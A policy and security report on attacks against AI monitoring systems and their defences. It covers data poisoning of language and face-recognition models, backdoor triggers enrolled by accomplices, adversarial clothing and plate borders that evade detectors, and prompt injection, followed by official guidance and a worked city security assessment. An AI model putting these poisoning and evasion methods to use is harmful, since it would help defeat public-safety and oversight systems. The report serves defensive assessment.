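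A system that regularly retrains on public posts would be much easier to poison, because the people it monitors would write its training data. Having staff label the posts would stop crude attacks that depend on false labels. It would not stop the clean-label attacks that Fendley and colleagues also describe, in which every planted item carries a label that a person would accept as correct.

### Poisoned reference examples in health monitoring

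Some systems give a language model a few labelled examples with each request, so an attacker who alters those examples may be able to influence the model's answers without retraining it. Jhuma and Faisal (2025), in *From Theory to Practice*, tested this with tweets about human metapneumovirus, a respiratory virus. They gave the model Zephyr-7B five labelled tweets and asked it whether another tweet was positive, negative or neutral. They then altered the examples by replacing words with synonyms or adding "not". The paper reports that 67 per cent of the answers changed.

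This is weak evidence of poisoning. Accuracy was 33 per cent with clean examples and rose to 37 per cent with poisoned ones. Random guessing among three labels would produce about 33 per cent. Two independent sets of random guesses would disagree two-thirds of the time, almost exactly the reported rate of change. The paper mentions a placeholder function that simulated the model's predictions "for demonstration purposes", so the results may not come from a working model.

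The reported defence has similar problems. A filter for statistically unusual examples flagged 874 of 50,285, whether the researchers had poisoned a quarter or all of them. Even if every flagged example was poisoned, the filter caught only 7 per cent of the poison in the first case and 1.7 per cent in the second. Accuracy after filtering was 46.67 per cent at every level of poisoning, which is hard to explain if the poison had any effect.

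The risk is still plausible, and an agency could measure it properly. It would run the same posts twice with clean examples to see how often the answers change without tampering, then run them with altered examples and compare. The system's exposure depends on how the examples are chosen. An outsider has little influence if analysts pick them by hand and rarely change them, but anyone with an account can try to supply one if software automatically retrieves recent posts that resemble the one under review.

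### Backdoors in face recognition

In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues described the threat to face recognition, with payment apps as one example. Later research questioned how realistic such attacks were. *Trembling triggers* (2020) points out that researchers had tested face backdoors with identical triggers in training and in use, whereas a real object looks different each time a camera captures it. *Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls poisoning the training data "far from feasible", because attackers often don't know which system they are attacking.

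*SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough recent test, which covered whole face recognition systems instead of single models. In a typical system, a detector finds the face, a liveness check rejects printed photographs and screens, and an extractor turns the face into a list of numbers, which the system compares with the ones it has stored. The researchers put a backdoor into one of these models at a time and tested 15 attacks on 20 combinations of models.

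The attack needs an accomplice, who shows the trigger while enrolling, so that the system stores a face with the trigger in view. Anyone who later shows the same trigger may pass as the accomplice. Nearly all the backdoored models worked as well as clean ones on ordinary faces, and tests of individual models reached success rates of up to 100 per cent. Success against a whole system was often much lower, because the trigger had to get past every stage. In one system with a small patch as the trigger:

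- The detector found 99.0 per cent of the faces.
- The liveness check accepted 20.5 per cent of those.
- The extractor wrongly matched 97.8 per cent of the pairs that remained.
- The overall success rate was 0.990 × 0.205 × 0.978, or 19.8 per cent.

Other backdoors in the same system succeeded between 0.2 and 93.4 per cent of the time. However, the clean liveness check wrongly rejected 96 per cent of genuine, unaltered faces, which would make the system unusable at an airport. A system that accepted genuine travellers might respond differently to the triggers, so these success rates may not apply to it.

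In a physical test, the researchers used a beige sticky note as the trigger and photographed ten people over two days. The attack worked about 70 per cent of the time when both photographs came from the same day, but only about 20 per cent when they came from different days. It could also fail if a hand covered two sides of the note or someone drew on it.

The amount of poisoned data mattered too. The backdoor worked almost every time when 0.05 per cent of the training images carried the trigger, but almost never at 0.01 per cent. The model learned from batches of 1,024 images, so a poisoned image appeared in roughly every second batch at the higher rate and every tenth batch at the lower one. Le Roux and colleagues suggest that the model forgot the trigger between poisoned batches. The experiment reduced the number and the share of poisoned images together, so it can't show which one mattered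 and doesn't contradict the 250-document result.

These results are more relevant to a door or border gate than to a street camera. People enrol themselves for access to a building, so an accomplice might manage to show the trigger while enrolling. This would be harder with a police list built from custody photographs, because an officer would notice a sticky note beside the suspect's face. The researchers also tried backdoors that need no accomplice, but these never succeeded more than 15.2 per cent of the time in tests of the extractor alone. A guard who compared the two faces would probably catch the impostor, but an unattended gate has no such check.

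### Clothing, masks and plates in front of cameras

Evasion does not require access to the training data, so it avoids the main obstacle to poisoning. Much of the recent work targets person detectors, which find people in an image before other software tracks or identifies them. If the detector misses someone, the other software may be unable to track or identify that person.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), volunteers wore specially designed clothing 3, 5 or 7 metres from a thermal camera, which records heat instead of visible light.

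| Clothing | Success indoors | Success outdoors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Designed to fool the detector | 80% | 77% |
| Random pattern | 27% | 23% |
| Ordinary | 7% | 8% |

The random pattern also hid people fairly often, so the special design accounts for only part of the effect. In visible light, printed camouflage from *AdvTiles* (2026) succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect.

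Adversarial clothing can be conspicuous to people. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, tried to avoid this with a black T-shirt that looks plain until it is heated. The pattern then appeared within 50 seconds and evaded visible and infrared detection more than 80 per cent of the time.

An attacker also has to know, or guess, which detector a city uses. *VFACamou* (2026) compares four earlier clothing methods on eight detectors. One method scored 62 against one detector and 5 against another, so a success rate on a single detector does not reliably predict the rate on others.

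Most success rates are calculated per image, but a surveillance system usually has many images of each person. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, argue that tests should also cover time, distance and different cameras. Suppose a camera analyses ten images a second and a person crosses its view in ten seconds. If an attack hides the person in 80 of those 100 images, the detector still finds them in the other 20, which tracking software may be able to connect.

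Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, designed shirts, trousers and hats to keep the wearer from being detected throughout a walking video. They report that the clothing worked reliably indoors and outdoors. Evidence is still lacking for longer distances. The thermal comparison stopped at 7 metres, but a camera on a tall pole may watch people much further away.

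Human review of alerts does not help when a detector misses someone, because the system sends no alert. Someone watching the live video could still see the person, and a strange pattern on their clothing might attract attention, so this kind of clothing is the greatest threat when nobody is watching the cameras.

A mask pattern may also fool face recognition without any poisoning. Le Roux and colleagues digitally added one to existing photographs. In the system they analysed in detail, it produced false matches 24 per cent of the time with unaltered models. This rate was slightly higher than that of the backdoor with the small patch, although an accomplice would still have to enrol wearing the mask. They gave no success rate for a real mask in front of a camera.

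In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates*, Kalidasu and Ganapathy (2026) tested a printed border that surrounds a licence plate without covering it. Under the best conditions, it cut correct readings by 60 per cent. A second version made the plate reader report a chosen false number 18 per cent of the time, but that number differed from the real one by only two characters, so framing the owner of a completely different plate would probably be harder.

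The border cost less than $100 to make, and AI coding assistants wrote all the software, so the attack needed little money or programming skill. It did need a copy of the plate reader's model. The researchers designed it for one car, one plate and one open-source reader, and did not test it on Flock's cameras or any other commercial product.

A Flock camera typically takes 28 images of a passing vehicle, so if the border spoiled 60 per cent of them, about 11 would still be usable. However, the border might spoil all of them, since they show the same plate from similar angles. An officer who compared the photograph with the alert would see the real plate number. A search of old records may not include that check, so another driver could have a false sighting on record that nobody questions.

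### Defences and their measured limits

None of these studies documents the poisoning of a deployed public surveillance system. This is only mildly reassuring, because a good backdoor stays hidden until someone uses the trigger, and a false result could then look like an ordinary mistake. The evidence for defences also comes from laboratories.

If a developer records where and when it obtained each training item, staff who find one planted post can look for others from the same source and retrain the model without them. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that anyone can write on, and comparing saved copies of a page to spot comments added later. They did not measure how much poison either step would remove. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because they can inspect the data after the attacker has planted the poison. An agency that buys a finished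 model usually lacks that advantage, because the supplier holds the data.

Ordinary filters remove a lot of planted text, but mostly because they remove a lot of text of any kind. In tests by Graf and colleagues, 5.5 per cent of planted comments passed, compared with 7.2 per cent of genuine ones. A filter built to detect planted text would have to be nearly perfect. If an attacker planted 25,000 documents and the filter caught 99 per cent, 250 would still get through.

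Face recognition developers have a more promising option. Le Roux and colleagues noticed that models learned the poisoned identity unusually fast, so they removed the ten identities that the model learned fastest early in training. This eliminated the backdoor in all five types of extractor they tested, and the models still performed normally even though nine of the removed identities were unpoisoned. Only someone who trains the model can use this method, and an attacker might evade it by finding a way to make models learn the poisoned identity more slowly.

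In a held-out trigger test, testers try objects or phrases that they have kept out of the training data and hidden from the supplier, and check whether any of them changes the model's output. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a way to narrow the search to objects such as green sunglasses or a red hat. The real trigger was among the method's top five suggestions 74 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for trying every candidate. The search is harder for language models, since a trigger could be almost any phrase.

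An operator can run two models from different suppliers on the same input and send disagreements to a person. This costs more and requires at least one of the models to be unpoisoned. Le Roux and colleagues expect a version of this method to work against their face backdoors but did not test it. Language models from different suppliers may share the same poison if their training data overlaps. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, provides 97 per cent of the documents in one open training collection and all of those in two others.

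Camera evasion needs different defences because the model has not changed. Dela Cruz and colleagues suggest using visible and thermal cameras together and treating a disagreement between them as a warning. This should catch clothing that fools only one type of camera. But *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) reports clothing that evaded several detectors combining both types, at distances of 2 to 15 metres.

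Operators can measure a site's miss rate by having staff walk past the cameras at recorded times, in ordinary and patterned clothing, by day and by night, and counting how many of them the system misses. The system's own alerts cannot provide this rate.

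## What official guidance and law require

Most of the defences described so far are optional for operators, because no single law or standard covers an AI monitoring system from its cameras to its outside partners. The most complete official advice on poisoned and altered data is voluntary. The FBI's binding rules on logins cover only certain police data, and the European Union's requirements for police AI will not apply until December 2027.

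### The joint guidance on AI data security

*AI Data Security* (2025) is non-binding advice that the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with CISA, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is mainly for organisations that use AI in their daily work, including federal civilian agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. City police are not among the intended readers, but most of the advice would suit them.

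The guidance lists ten general measures. Organisations should use reliable sources and record where each item came from, detect changes with cryptographic hashes, and have people digitally sign each revision they make. They should process data on trusted infrastructure, classify data and limit access, encrypt data, and store it on certified devices. The remaining measures are to use privacy-preserving techniques, erase old drives securely and keep reassessing the risks.

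A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. It can prove that a record hasn't changed since the hash was computed, but not that the record is accurate. An outdated citizenship code in Social Security's files would pass every hash check, and it comes from the kind of authoritative source the guidance recommends.

Under the advice on classification, AI output should generally have the same classification as its input data, so a two-sentence summary of a restricted police file needs the same protection as the file.

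The guidance then covers three risk areas in detail: the data supply chain, maliciously modified data and data drift.

The data supply chain includes everyone who collects, hosts or edits data before a developer trains a model on it. NSA (2025) describes two cheap ways to poison large public collections. In the first, *split-view poisoning*, the attacker targets collections that are only lists of web addresses. Some of the addresses expire, and whoever buys them controls what later users download. Buying enough to poison a collection often costs about $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60. If the curator publishes a hash of each item, developers can discard anything that has changed.

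*Frontrunning poisoning* targets sites that anyone can edit. Wikipedia saves copies of its pages at known times twice a month, so an attacker can make a false edit just before a page is copied, when other editors have no time to remove it. By one estimate, attackers could poison up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia this way. Sites can defend against this by copying pages in random order or by freezing edits until someone has reviewed them.

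Neither defence works well for text that software gathers from the open web, because nobody holds a trusted original. The agencies suggest accepting an item only if it appears on many sites, but this helps only if the sites are independent. They advise organisations not to use such data if they cannot check it. A police force that buys a commercial language model can hardly follow this advice and has to rely on the supplier's assurances, because suppliers train these models on huge amounts of web text.

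The guidance's measures against maliciously modified data include looking for statistical anomalies before training, filtering the data, securing the training process, removing duplicates and comparing the answers of several models. The guidance also covers missing metadata, such as when and how someone collected a record. That part would apply to ELITE if it showed an officer an address without the date of the warrant it came from.

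When there are few poisoned examples, the guidance recommends adding enough clean data to outnumber them. This measure now looks weak, because extra clean text did not prevent the backdoor in the later experiment by Souly and colleagues. Extra data may still dilute cruder kinds of poisoning, but an agency should not count it as protection against a backdoor.

Data drift occurs when the data a system receives no longer resembles its training data. A plate reader could drift when a state introduces a new plate design, and a classifier of posts could drift as slang changes. The agencies recommend monitoring inputs and outputs and retraining regularly. They also say that a slow change is more likely to be drift and an abrupt one is more likely to be an attack.

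This rule is a reasonable first guess, but it can both raise false alarms and miss attacks. One of the guidance's own examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres, which happens overnight without an attacker. An attacker could also poison the data slowly, and a good backdoor barely changes average accuracy. An assessor should therefore trace the data after an abrupt change, but shouldn't take steady accuracy as proof that nobody has tampered with the data.

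The guidance does not discuss prompt injection. It treats insiders mainly as people who might alter data, so it offers little help in preventing misuse of access, such as an officer looking up a former partner.

### NIST's classification and unfinished control sets

NIST released the final version of its classification of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, on 24 March 2025, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025). The classification covers prompt injection in detail, which fills one of the gaps in the joint guidance. It gives assessors a shared vocabulary and a list of possible defences, but it sets no minimum standard and does not require anyone to run tests.

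NIST is also developing more practical instructions. Its publication SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls, and an *overlay* selects and adapts controls from it for one type of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) lists five planned overlays:

- The overlay for generative assistants would suit a tool that summarises tips.
- The overlay for predictive systems would suit software that classifies vehicles or posts.
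- The overlay for single AI agents would suit an assistant that can search several databases by itself.
- The overlay for groups of agents would apply if several such assistants worked together.
- The overlay for developers would apply to the companies that build the models.

NIST had hoped to issue the first public draft early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In October 2026 the project page still had only an annotated outline of the predictive overlay, a discussion draft that NIST (2026) had prepared for a January workshop. Organisations will be free to choose how many of the suggestions to adopt.

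The title uses "Super Intelligence" because that term has replaced "Artificial Intelligence" in federal use. It does not refer to a more powerful kind of system. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the executive order of 29 September that made this change, and NIST renamed the project three weeks later. Older documents keep their original names, so an assessor may need to search for both terms.

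### The FBI's rules on logins and audit logs

American police have to follow the FBI's *Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy* (2024) when they handle the FBI's criminal justice information, such as criminal histories. The 2024 edition is version 6.0, and version 6.1 took effect on 26 June 2026. According to the California Department of Justice's *Information Bulletin* (2026), version 6.1 covers police, contractors and private companies that have access to this information or support the services that use it.

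The CJIS Security Policy has required multi-factor authentication since version 5.9.2, according to NIST's *Final Publication Available*. Fisher, Ajmo and colleagues (2025) say this is because most recent breaches have involved compromised credentials. The requirement covers both ordinary and administrator accounts. Auditors could sanction non-compliance from 1 October 2024, according to the *Sample Audit Checklist for CJIS Security Policy (CJISSECPOL) Area 6* (2024) from NIGC, the US gaming regulator for tribal lands.

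Flock still treated multi-factor authentication as optional a year after that date. This does not prove that any customer broke the policy, because a city's own plate sightings may not count as criminal justice information. An alert list copied from the FBI's files is much more likely to count. An agency should therefore settle in writing which parts of its system the policy covers.

The FBI's *CJIS Security Policy* (2023) updated its audit rules, including those on which events systems must log, what each record must contain and how agencies store the logs. Version 6.1 also includes the rule on reviewing audit logs in ordinary users' training. Agencies must document which users have access to the information and to the components that handle it. A city that kept such a list for its cameras would be more likely to notice if hundreds of unexpected outside agencies had access. However, a log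 can include every technical detail of a search but list a reason, such as "inv", that is too vague to explain why the search was made.

Version 6.1 also raises the minimum encryption key length from 128 to 256 bits and requires monthly instead of quarterly checks for missing software updates. Staff must now report a suspected incident internally at once, without waiting to confirm it. The longer key would not have protected the clips on the stegan0gram camera, because the thieves found the key in readable storage.

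FBI (2024) gives each requirement a priority and a date for audits or sanctions. OpenFox, which sells software to police, reports that agencies currently face sanctions only for the highest-priority requirements and have a grace period through September 2027 for the rest. Specops, a password security company, describes a June 2025 audit in which the FBI found gaps in the Washington State Patrol's multi-factor authentication for both ordinary and administrator accounts. Specops adds that version 6.1 was not yet the baseline for audits, so an agency that passes an audit may not meet the newest rules.

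### The US rules for high-impact AI

Federal agencies must also take extra precautions with high-impact AI under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the director of the White House budget office. The memorandum does not cover city or state police or national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to follow its section on high-impact uses.

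An agency must test a high-impact tool before deployment in a way that reflects real conditions. It must also write an impact assessment that covers the tool's purpose and benefits, the quality of its data, and its effects on privacy and civil rights. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these and the other minimum practices, and must stop using a tool that does not comply.

These requirements have two main exceptions. Agencies can run small, temporary pilots without the full precautions if their chief AI officer certifies the pilots. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Each waiver needs a written justification and a yearly review. The agency must report it to the budget office within 30 days and must normally publish a summary.

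### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets duties for high-risk systems, which include some used in law enforcement, biometrics and migration. *Article 15* requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Suppliers must state each system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, evasion and attacks on confidentiality.

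Article 15 leaves later standards to define "appropriate" and choose the accuracy measure. A system can have high overall accuracy even when a large share of its flags are wrong, so a useful standard would also require suppliers to report precision. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, identifies shortcomings in these provisions and is meant to inform the standards and benchmarks that will add the missing detail.

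The wording of Article 15 also limits what it covers. It refers to "unauthorised third parties" who exploit a system's vulnerabilities, a phrase that does not naturally describe an officer with a valid login. It covers inputs designed to make a model err, but a model makes no error when it accurately summarises a false tip.

Article 15 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in law enforcement, as National Law Review confirms. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also lists biometrics and migration in this group.

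Article 15 will apply to systems already in use by December 2027 only after their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A system counts as already in use if the first unit of its model went on the market or into service by December 2027. A police force could therefore install more units of an existing model in 2028, and they would not have to comply until August 2030 if the design stayed the same.

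### Coverage of the seven points

The table compares the instruments at each point on the data path. It leaves out NIST's overlays because they are unfinished.

| Point | Joint guidance | NIST classification | FBI policy | US high-impact rules | Article 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | Partly: origin and accuracy of data | Partly: deliberate false input, not honest errors | Partly: protects covered data, whether or not they are true | Yes: data quality and fitness for purpose | Partly: resilience to errors and crafted inputs |
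| Transmission | Yes: encryption and hashes | No | Yes: 256-bit encryption | Left to general federal security rules | Partly: security suited to the risk |
| Storage | Yes: encryption, signatures and deletion | Partly: poisoned or extracted data | Yes: encryption outside secure premises | Left to general federal security rules | Partly: security suited to the risk |
| Model | Yes: poisoning and drift, but not prompt injection | Yes: the most detailed list of attacks | Partly: as one component of a covered system | Yes: testing before use | Yes: accuracy, poisoning and evasion |
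| Alert | Partly: monitoring of outputs | Partly: outputs that an attack has altered | Partly: if it contains covered data | Yes: if officials mainly rely on it | Partly: stated accuracy |
| User | Partly: access controls | Partly: users who attack the model | Yes: logins, logs and training | Partly: clear expectations for staff | Little |
| Outside partner | Yes: suppliers of data and models | Partly: attacks through suppliers | Yes: contractors and other agencies | Partly: suppliers to federal agencies | Little: other articles cover suppliers |

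The entry for fitness for purpose matters because many SAVE errors came from using records for a purpose they did not suit. An impact assessment under Vought's memorandum must consider this kind of mismatch, but the memorandum covers only AI, which SAVE does not appear to use. A rule that applied to any automated match with serious consequences would catch more errors than one limited to AI.

### Systems classed as not high-impact

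An agency that decides a tool is not high-impact can skip the special testing and the impact assessment. The classification depends on whether officials use the tool's output as a principal basis for a decision, which leaves a lot of room for judgement. AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants can affect who gets a job, but the government's personnel office advised in August 2026 that it is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

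This problem is older than the 2025 rules. The Federation of American Scientists explains that the Biden administration had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety, and the rights category already used the "principal basis" test. The Federation warns that federal governance could become fragmented and leave people unevenly protected.

Under Vought's memorandum, a tool can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision. Analysts' review of every tip therefore does not by itself justify ICE's label for its tip tool. ICE would also need evidence that analysts do not rely mainly on what the model writes, such as results from a test with planted false summaries.

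If a tool belongs to a category that the rules presume to be high-impact, as ELITE does, an official who decides it is not high-impact must justify that decision in writing, and the agency must normally publish a summary. The memorandum does not require the same justification for tools outside those categories, such as the tip tool, so the public learns less about those decisions. Publishing a short reason for the decision on every law enforcement tool that handles personal data would close this gap with little effort.

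Some oversight remains despite the label. DHS records that the tip tool has an authorisation to operate, the general security approval for federal information systems. But under the memorandum, that approval is separate from the review of AI risks, so a tool can have secure servers and still produce misleading summaries.

### Certificates that rest on the supplier's word

The joint guidance recommends that buyers get a formal certificate from the supplier of a model or dataset, stating that it is free of known compromised data. The word "known" weakens this assurance considerably, because a supplier could honestly sign without ever looking for poisoned data. A thorough search that turned up a doubtful source might even prevent it from signing. The guidance partly addresses this by encouraging suppliers to describe their filtering methods and provide evidence that they work, and buyers should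 give that evidence more weight than the certificate.

Federal testing can have a similar weakness. If an agency cannot access a model's code or data, Vought allows it to query the model and observe the answers, or to send the supplier test data and receive the results. Querying the model is much better because the agency sees the answers itself. A supplier that runs the test could tune the model to those questions or leave out bad results. Vought separately recommends checking that suppliers do not train on test data, which is easier if the agency keeps some questions secret.

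In the EU category that includes police AI, independent assessors currently have a role only for biometric systems, so suppliers of other high-risk police tools can assess their own products. Under the 2026 amendments, set out in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, automatically counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. It still has to meet the accuracy and robustness requirements, so a buyer should ask for separate evidence on those.

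The amendments also help buyers of complex systems. Companies that supply a model or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access they will provide. Free, open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models.

The FBI's policy depends less on suppliers' claims because the FBI audits agencies. LoginTC's *CJIS MFA Requirements at a Glance* says that no vendor can be "CJIS-certified" and that each agency must make sure its partners comply. LoginTC sells login software, so it has nothing to gain from denying that vendors can be certified. A city should not accept a compliance badge on a supplier's website as proof.

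### The case for lighter duties

US officials argue that heavy rules would slow useful technology. In *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a June 2026 executive order, President Trump credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Vought wants precautions to be proportionate to the expected risk. Delay does have drawbacks. If a tool helps analysts find urgent tips sooner, each month of paperwork leaves some of those tips waiting longer.

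The EU gave a more practical reason for its postponement. Technical standards were late, and some countries had not yet set up the authorities to enforce the rules. Suppliers would have had to spend heavily on compliance without knowing which tests their products had to pass, and some might have had to redo the work when the standards appeared.

Suppliers can also argue against rules that prescribe particular defences. According to the joint guidance, nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering poisoned data out of web-scale datasets. Its advice to add more clean data shows how quickly a particular defence can become outdated.

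These are good reasons to phase in duties and let suppliers choose their methods, but weaker reasons to skip tests, because the problems an untested tool causes often fall on other people. After the quick launch of the expanded SAVE, for example, county clerks and wrongly flagged voters had to deal with its mistakes. Testing can also be quick. An agency could invent a few hundred tips, run them through the model and check the summaries within days, without seeing the supplier's code.

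## A worked security assessment of a city monitoring system

Eastmere is an invented city that has piloted an AI monitoring system for a year, and its council must now decide whether to make the system permanent. The system has 400 licence-plate readers, a language model that scans public posts for threats, a web form for tips and a copy of the state's alert list. The police department's 600 users ran 120,000 searches during the pilot, and the council has allowed 200 partner agencies to search the city's records. The figures and results are also invented, but the calculations would work the same way for a real city.

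The assessment follows a fixed order: scope and authority, data map, threat model, tests, scoring, decision, repair and retest.

### Scope and authority to test

Security assessments in the United States usually start from SP 800-115, a guide to technical security testing that Souppaya and Scarfone (2008) wrote for NIST. They intended it as an overview of techniques, not a complete testing programme. It includes a template for rules of engagement, the detailed guidelines and constraints that the parties set before a test begins (NIST, 2008).

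Eastmere's rules name the systems, the dates, the permitted methods and the person who can halt a test at any hour. The police chief can't authorise everything alone, so the camera supplier, the company that hosts the language model and the state agency that owns the alert list also have to sign. The partner agencies have not agreed to testing of their networks, so the assessors can only ask them for evidence.

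That gap goes into the final report. *AI security testing*, from the AI Exchange of the software security nonprofit OWASP, advises testers to set minimum coverage in advance, report every untested threat as a finding, and combine attacks on the AI with ordinary security tests. Eastmere's assessors take their AI tests, including one for indirect prompt injection, from OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*. The guide appeared in November 2025 and covers applications, models, data and infrastructure, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. These guides are mainly about software, so the assessors write their own tests for improper searches, old records and how officers respond to alerts.

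The rules must also protect bystanders. Each planted tip is an accusation against an invented person at an empty, city-owned building. A supervisor who does not handle tips keeps the list of planted ones and can stop officers before they set out.

Finally, before anyone runs a test, the council decides which results would stop deployment. Otherwise, the police and the supplier could argue that whatever the testers found was tolerable.

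### Data map

The assessors follow one plate and one tip through the system and list every copy. If each of Eastmere's 400 cameras photographs about 2,400 vehicles a day, as the one that stegan0gram copied did, together they record 960,000 sightings a day. With a 30-day storage limit, the database holds almost 29 million sightings.

The map has to come from the system's actual settings, because staff may be wrong about them. The Almanac (2026) reported that incorrect settings in Redwood City, California, let unauthorised agencies and Flock employees search the police database at least 99 times in two years. The police chief said these searches did not match how she had expected the system to be configured.

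Eastmere exports its settings and finds 209 agencies with access, nine more than the council approved. The map also shows that each patrol car carries its own copy of the alert list, and that the supplier of the post monitor keeps every summary for 90 days.

### Threat model

Next, the assessors list the access each attacker starts with, from a thief with a ladder to an officer with a valid login. Someone who writes a hostile post may know which language model the city uses, because the contract is public.

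The threat model includes failures that involve no attacker, such as a stolen car that stays on the alert list after it is recovered. It also includes a foreign state recruiting one of the supplier's engineers. Eastmere has neither the money nor the authority to test for this, so the assessors list it as untested and ask what such an engineer could access.

### Tests at the seven points

| Point | Question | Test | Evidence to demand | Result that stops deployment |
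| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source | What can a thief read on a stolen camera? Can a false tip send officers to someone? | Take down working cameras and copy their storage; plant false tips | The copied storage; a record of what happened to each tip | Testers can view footage, or a tip becomes a lead without independent evidence |
| Transmission | Can someone upload sightings under a camera's identity? | Try to upload from a camera that staff have reported stolen | Server records of accepted and rejected uploads | The server accepts a sighting from that camera |
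| Storage | Who can read, change, delete and restore records? | Check every account, follow marked records past their deletion date, and repair a corrupted copy | Account export, supplier's assurance reports, timed log of the repair | An account with no named owner can change records, or staff cannot tell false records from true ones |
| Model | Can hostile text or an update mislead analysts? | Run a secret set of posts and tips through each version | Every input and output, with the model's version | An instruction in a post hides a threat from analysts |
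| Alert | Are entries current, and do officers check them? | Trace entries to their cases, time a deletion, and stage alerts in training | Case files, times of each update, video of the exercise | A patrol car still gives an alert an hour after the state has cleared a vehicle |
| User | Does each login belong to one person, and would anyone notice misuse? | Check all accounts, read a sample of searches, and try to edit the log | Complete audit log, shift rosters, case files | An account works without a second login check, or a user can alter the log |
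| Outside partner | Who can search, and why do they? | Compare the exported access list with signed agreements; request the cases behind a sample of searches | Settings, agreements and partners' replies | An agency without an agreement has access |

### Cameras, logins and suppliers

Eastmere's 400 cameras are of two models. Cameras with the same hardware and software have the same flaws, so the testers can assess all 400 by stealing two of each model and checking the software versions of the rest. They can open 19 days of short clips on the older model, which is used at 150 sites. The server rejects uploads from the stolen cameras once staff report the theft, but staff take nine hours to notice that the cameras are gone.

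The assessors check every account, because an attacker needs only one weak one. They compare all 600 accounts with personnel records and find 14 that belong to people who have left or are on leave. They also find that the supplier's support staff share an account that can read the whole database and has no two-factor authentication.

City police departments can easily neglect to check their suppliers. The City of Minneapolis's *Minneapolis Police Department Automated License Plate Reader Program Report* (2026) found that the police met every legal requirement but had never requested or reviewed independent assessments of their supplier. Nobody was clearly responsible for doing so. Eastmere's supplier provides a penetration test like the one Bishop Fox did for Flock, but the test does not cover the city's settings or the shared support account.

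Checking how data is shared also requires checking every search. Redwood City's chief said the unexpected searches made up about 0.001 per cent of all queries. At that rate, an auditor would have to read roughly 300,000 randomly chosen searches to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. A program that compared the name of every searching agency with the approved list would find them all in minutes, except those made with a borrowed login.

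Neither the Redwood City police nor Flock could determine whether the searches had returned images from the city's cameras. Eastmere therefore asks for a log that records what each search returned as well as who ran it. *Feds ‘improperly’ accessed S.F. license-plate surveillance data, audit finds* (Vân Neely, Fahmy and Rivano Barros, 2026) reports that an audit in San Francisco also found improper access to the city's license-plate data, in this case by federal agencies.

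### How many searches to read

A computer can compare agency names, but a person has to judge whether an officer had a good reason for a search. Nobody can read all 120,000, so the assessors draw a random sample. If a share *p* of all searches is improper, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one is:

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

- If 1 per cent are improper, a sample of 300 contains at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or 95 per cent.
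- If 0.1 per cent are improper, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same probability, because 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is also 95 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the log is complete, that every search is equally likely to be selected, and that the reviewer recognises any improper search they read. The last assumption is the weakest, since an officer can enter a plausible false reason. The next table shows the effect of the reviewer missing some improper searches when 1 per cent of all searches are improper.

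| Share of improper searches that the reviewer recognises | Chance of finding one in a sample of 300 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 95% | 299 |
| Half | 78% | 598 |
| One in five | 45% | 1,497 |

Eastmere measures this share by mixing 40 invented improper searches into a practice pile, each with a plausible reason and a matching roster. The reviewers recognise 20. The assessors therefore draw 600 real searches instead of 300, and the reviewers find three improper ones, or 0.5 per cent. Since they probably miss about half, the best estimate of the true rate is 1 per cent, or 1,200 searches in the pilot year. This estimate is rough because it rests on three cases, and the true figure could easily be half or twice as high.

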